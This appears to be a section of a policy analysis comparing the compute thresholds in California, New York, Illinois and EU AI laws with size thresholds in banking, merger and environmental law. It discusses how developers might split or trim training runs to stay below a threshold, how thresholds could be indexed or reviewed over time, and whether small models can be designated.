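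Older law helps most with splitting between companies. California, New York and Illinois all add affiliates' revenue together, using a test of common control like the one for air permits. That test would not cover two independent companies that share the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another adds 10^25. The finished model is above the threshold, but California's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person" has used, and neither company used enough alone. It is unclear whether the second company must count the first one's operations. New York and Illinois, unlike California, define a person to include a group "acting in concert", which should cover a planned split.

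Ball and Ramakrishnan expect crude evasion to be obvious because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. This seems right for shell companies, but it is less reassuring for arrangements such as Nvidia's deal with Groq, which was public and still had a size of zero under merger law.

No rule about splitting covers compute used after training. Many recent models perform better when they use more compute for inference, the process of producing an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that every compute threshold in force counts training compute and none imposes a duty based on inference compute. A developer can therefore make a system more capable by increasing inference compute, without bringing it closer to a threshold.

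### No index fits

The best algorithms need less compute each year to achieve the same result, so models trained at a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the largest training runs also keep growing, by about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024 according to Heim and Koessler, which is a reason to raise it.

Suppose that each year a given level of capability takes a third as much compute as the year before, and the largest training runs use four times as much. After three years, a threshold meant to cover the same capability would have to fall from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24. A threshold meant to keep pace with the largest runs would have to rise to 6.4 × 10^27, about 1,700 times as high. By comparison, the choice between indexing the $100 billion bank threshold to consumer prices or to GDP made a difference of 13%.

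Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the harm the law addresses. It should fall if the law is meant to catch any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because such a model is no safer when others overtake it. It should rise if the aim is to reveal the unfamiliar risks of the newest models. California has chosen the second aim. From 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year how to keep the act's definitions at the frontier. In the same act, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, but left them to future legislation.

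If the American threshold stays at 10^26 operations, it will soon cover many more models. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The same thing happened on a larger scale when the 100-ton threshold was applied to carbon dioxide. The revenue test will exempt some of these models' developers from the heavier duties.

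Unlike the EPA, the European Commission can amend thresholds set in legislation. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Californian officials can only advise the legislature. The $500 million revenue test is an ordinary money threshold, so a price or wage index would suit it, but none of the three states has adopted one.

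### Too few developers to show bunching

Only a handful of models had exceeded 10^26 operations when Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* described the Illinois act, whereas the French studies had thousands of firms to count. If a researcher expected four models in the bin just below the threshold, chance alone would produce between one and seven about 93% of the time, so even a near doubling would not show that developers were avoiding the threshold. Developers also often keep their compute secret. Ball and Ramakrishnan could not establish whether OpenAI's best models of early 2025 were above the threshold.

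Developers could still avoid a compute threshold by making small cuts. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game because a developer that uses less of it gets a weaker model. That holds for large cuts, but a small cut would barely weaken the model. A developer planning 1.05 × 10^26 operations could get below the 10^26 threshold by using 5% less compute, which is about 13 days of growth if compute quadruples each year. Banks just above the $10 billion threshold face a similar choice. A developer planning 10^27 operations would have to cut 90% and would surely comply instead.

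The burden is also small so far. The state laws mostly require disclosure, and California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Heavier duties at the same threshold would give developers more reason to avoid crossing it.

Because there are so few companies, investigators can examine each one instead of relying on statistics. A developer's internal plans would show whether it ended a training run early to stay below the threshold. Employees may be the best source of such evidence. California protects employees who report violations of its act, but New York removed its own protections in March.

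### Small models

Bradford's case for exempting small firms holds only where smaller firms do less harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that OpenAI's o1-mini was almost certainly below the American compute threshold but could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Many small models can also work together on one task, and the laws do not count their combined compute.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) draws a different objection from the history of financial crises. A small system built into critical infrastructure may endanger society more than a huge model that few people use. Judging banks by assets alone raises a similar problem, and the G-SIB score shows one way to address it, by counting links to other institutions as well as size. An AI regulator could count users or dependent businesses, but only after a model is released.

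One lesson from environmental law is to set lower thresholds for sensitive cases, such as Ireland's bogs. The AI equivalent would be a lower compute threshold for models trained on dangerous material, such as data about pathogens. The state laws instead cover only models that are "trained on a broad data set" and designed for general use, so a specialised biology model is exempt at any size.

### Which design features could AI laws use?

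| Feature | What it would require in an AI law | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | An average of several years' revenue; nothing for compute, which only accumulates | The states use one calendar year |
| Aggregation | Adding up training stages, derived models and related companies | The states cover stages and affiliates; the EU covers stages and some derived models |
| List of near-threshold cases | Early notice of runs that approach the line | California and New York have none |
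| Reporting first | Disclosure duties, with checks on the numbers, before stricter rules | The states mostly require disclosure, without checking compute |
| Scheduled review | A fixed date, public reasons and someone with power to change the number | Yearly advice in California from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029; the Commission can change the EU number itself |
| Designation below the line | Criteria, and evidence that a smaller model meets them | EU only |

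A list of AI developers near the threshold would have to start much lower than Ofcom's list, which starts at 75% of the threshold. A developer whose largest training runs grow fourfold a year would go from 75% to 100% in about 11 weeks. To give a year's notice, the list would have to start at a quarter of the threshold, or 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The EU already requires developers to give notice at 10^25 operations, but they notify the Commission, not American states.

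The most direct way to address small models is to let regulators designate models that fall below the threshold. The EU's scientific panel may make regulators more likely to use this power, since a formal warning from scientists is harder to ignore than a general duty to watch the market. But designation can be slow. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission aims to finish a designation investigation within 12 months, which is long enough for the largest training runs to quadruple in size.

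SB 53 is a good model for scheduled review because it gives the reviewers criteria. They must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria favour training compute over tests of capability, even if capability is closer to what the law is meant to address. Maldonado proposes that a federal body write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a definition would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

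### Reasons to doubt the comparison

The older thresholds come from industries that change slowly. An economy growing at 5% a year takes about 28 years to quadruple, while the largest training runs quadrupled in size in one year. By that measure, California's yearly review is like reviewing a bank threshold every 28 years, and the review only produces advice, which the legislature must still act on. Classifying a new kind of service also takes time. In the EU, ChatGPT's classification involved a ten-month wait.

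Legislators also lack an agreed measure of the harm. The EPA could count tons, and Wollmann could count patients who died after clinics merged. The American AI laws address single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and there is no long record of such incidents from which to calculate a threshold. Bradford's formula requires an estimate of the benefit of regulating each unit of size. If compliance costs a developer $2 million a year, it is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points, but nobody can show whether it does. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the technical literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to be catastrophic.

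The state laws partly leave the question to the companies. Each large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, whereas a bank does not choose its own capital requirement in this way. *Beyond Training* cites a similar criticism of the EU act, that it leaves private actors to define risk.

Mistakes may also be harder to reverse with AI. A regulator that finds a synthetic minor source above its limit can order new controls, and a court can undo a merger, though with some difficulty. But if a developer publishes a model and others copy it, regulators can't recall the copies by designating the model later. This weakens the case for starting with disclosure and adding stricter duties once there is more evidence.

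Finally, a numerical threshold is most useful when many firms must apply it, as Kaplow argued. Only a few companies train frontier models, so officials could examine each one individually. But such a power can easily fall out of use, as the American council's record with nonbanks shows, and officials can also use it without explaining their decisions. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If so, developers already face a threshold that they cannot calculate, and with even a crude number they would at least know when to expect scrutiny.
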